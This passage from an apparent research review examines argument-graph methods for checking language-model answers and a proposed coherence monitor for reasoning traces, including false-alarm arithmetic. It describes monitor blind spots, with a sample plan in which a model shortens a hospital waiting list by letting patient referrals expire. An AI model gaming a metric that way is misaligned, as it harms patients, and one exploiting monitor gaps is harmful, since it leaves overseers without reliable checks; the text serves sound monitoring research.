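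Gorur and colleagues conclude that forecasting systems should enforce coherence because people aren't naturally coherent. But their definition of coherence may be too strict. About a third of the fictional forecasts were exactly 50%, which counts as coherent only if the arguments balance perfectly. Someone who finds one argument against a player mildly convincing could reasonably stay at 50%. The participants also said whether they agreed with the forecast, not whether it fit the arguments. Either way, reviewers who don't share a monitor's definition of coherence will probably dismiss many of its flags.

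### Building a graph around an answer

Argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, use the graph to decide whether a claim is true. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had a model write one argument for the claim and one against it. In a larger version, the model also wrote an argument for and against each of those two arguments. The model scored every argument, and DF-QuAD computed the strength of the claim. The claim counted as true if its strength was above 0.5.

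When the claim started at a neutral score of 0.5, with one argument per side, the graph was less accurate than asking the model directly in 21 of 22 combinations of model and dataset. When the claim started at the model's own confidence in it, the graph was more accurate in 8 combinations, equally accurate in 4 and less accurate in 10. GPT-4o, for example, judged 85% of medical claims correctly when asked directly, 74% with the neutral start and 83% when the claim started at its own confidence. Most of the recovery probably comes from reintroducing the direct answer.

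An advantage of an ArgLLM is that people can correct it. In one case, a user lowered a fallacious attacking argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changed the verdict from false to true. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website where users can change scores, add arguments and upload documents, but reports no tests of whether this leads to better decisions. The verdict follows from the graph by a fixed calculation, so Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation. But it explains only the calculation, not why the model wrote those arguments or gave them those scores.

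*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also measures how much each argument matters. Three copies of a model act as experts, each proposing an answer and debating the others' proposals. The program builds a graph for each answer and picks the answer with the greatest strength. To measure an argument's effect, it cuts the link from that argument to the claim it supports or attacks, then recomputes the result. In the train example, cutting the link from the live board or from the reply about the works would change the recommendation's strength the most, so a reviewer with little time should check those two first.

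Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with GPT-4o-mini on seven benchmarks. The middle column gives the best of four simpler methods, which used one or three answers and two different prompts:

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Best simple method | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.2% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 61.2% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 60.4% | 61.8% | 63.6% |
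| MuSR, team allocation | 53.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| MuSR, object placement | 52.3% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39.4% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 79.6% | 82.2% | 81.6% |

Only the gain on TruthfulQA is large. Majority voting was also a weak baseline, because Jin and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, which makes repeated answers very similar. When the experts disagreed, though, the graph corrected more errors than it introduced on six of the seven benchmarks.

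ARGORA's explanations are harder to trust because it can edit its argument graph to agree with a separate judge, which rates the answers without seeing the graph. If the judge confidently prefers an answer other than the graph's winner, ARGORA looks for a link whose removal would make the judge's answer win. The edited graph then supports the judge's choice but doesn't explain why the judge made it.

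ValidArgLLM, described in Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification*, checks an answer that a model has already given. A language model translates medical knowledge, a patient's symptoms and a proposed diagnosis into facts and rules, and an argumentation engine then looks for arguments that defeat the diagnosis. The main clause of a sentence becomes a strict rule, and the supporting clause becomes a defeasible one. This choice is questionable because writers often put an uncertain conclusion in the main clause and solid evidence in the supporting one.

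Galitsky tested ValidArgLLM on three sets of 1,000 answers, half of them with a randomly chosen incompatible detail added. GPT-5 alone scored an F1 of 0.53, 0.61 and 0.49 at detecting the damaged answers. The best version of ValidArgLLM on each set scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.68. Flagging every answer would score 0.67 on such a set, so GPT-5 was a very weak baseline. ValidArgLLM was clearly better than flagging everything on two of the three sets.

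In the November 2026 evaluation by Han and colleagues, their graph-based method scored 78.4% on debates, only slightly better than a specialized decision model without a graph (77.0%) and a majority vote over five ordinary answers (76.4%). The graph helped most when the decision model was unsure. When that model's confidence was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 wrong answers but changed 33 right ones to wrong, so it would make sense to skip the graph in those cases.

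With ten pieces of retrieved evidence per question, the grounded extension contained all ten in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. In those cases, grounded semantics gave no reason to trust one piece more than another. A coherence monitor would have the same problem with traces that contain few conflicts.

### What a monitor can and cannot catch

A coherence monitor can flag three kinds of fault. The first is an unsupported answer, as when the reasoning in a trace favors the 9:40 train but the answer is "take the coach". The second is a dropped objection, as when a trace includes the fact that the 9:40 doesn't run on Saturdays but never returns to it. The third is a contradiction, as when a trace contains claims that the same room is damp and that it is dry, without settling which is right. In each case, the monitor can identify the claims involved, so a reviewer doesn't have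 to read the whole trace.

It can't tell whether the model is pursuing an acceptable aim. Suppose a hospital asks a model to shorten a waiting list, and the model writes:

> The list counts only patients with a valid referral. Referrals expire after 90 days. If nobody contacts these patients, many referrals will expire. So the clinic should delay contacting them.

Every claim supports the conclusion and nothing attacks it, so the plan passes. A designer could add the argument that patients need treatment, but the check would then depend on the designer's values as well as on coherence. A monitor that checks directly for harmful intentions is more suitable for catching dangerous plans.

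The score also cannot reflect reasons that the model never writes down, such as the stray line in the power-cable example or an objection that the model detects but leaves out.

Automatic scores agree only loosely with people, even when judging only the text on the page. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) presents MarODE, which scores finished traces for smooth progress, repetition and agreement with evidence. The paper compares these scores with human ratings using Somers' D, which is 0 for a score unrelated to the ratings and 1 for one that ranks traces exactly as people do. MarODE reached between 0.17 and 0.34 on four datasets. Ignoring ties, it put 58% to 67% of pairs in the same order as people did. Most older scores and a judge model were close to 0. MarODE doesn't build an argument graph, so a graph-based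 monitor could do better or worse.

### False alarms when faults are rare

A monitor that looks accurate in a balanced test can be almost useless when faults are rare. Let $r$ be the share of traces with the fault, $d$ the share of faulty traces that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of good traces that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

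Assume that the monitor catches 80% of faulty traces and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a coherence monitor. For 100,000 traces, the results would be:

| Assumed share of faulty traces | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
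| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

In the last row, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag would need about 420 hours to find 80 faults, and the monitor would miss another 20. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.08% of good traces.

Galitsky puts the natural rate of faulty answers in the original datasets below 1%, compared with 50% in the test sets. Suppose the F1 of 0.80 came from catching 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flagging 20% of good ones. If 1% of answers were faulty, only about 4% of flagged answers would be faulty, and F1 would fall to about 0.07.

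A monitor based on argument graphs may have a false-alarm rate above 5%. With the extraction errors assumed earlier, a trace that answers five objections would trigger a false alarm about 38% of the time. Reviewers would then spend much of their time on the most careful traces, and might learn to ignore the flags.

One remedy is to flag a trace only when two monitors agree. If their errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.25% and the detection rate from 80% to 64%. With one fault in 1,000 traces, about 20% of flags would then be correct. The improvement would be much smaller if both monitors built graphs and made errors on the same phrasing, so the second monitor should work differently, for example by checking the facts or the model's actions.
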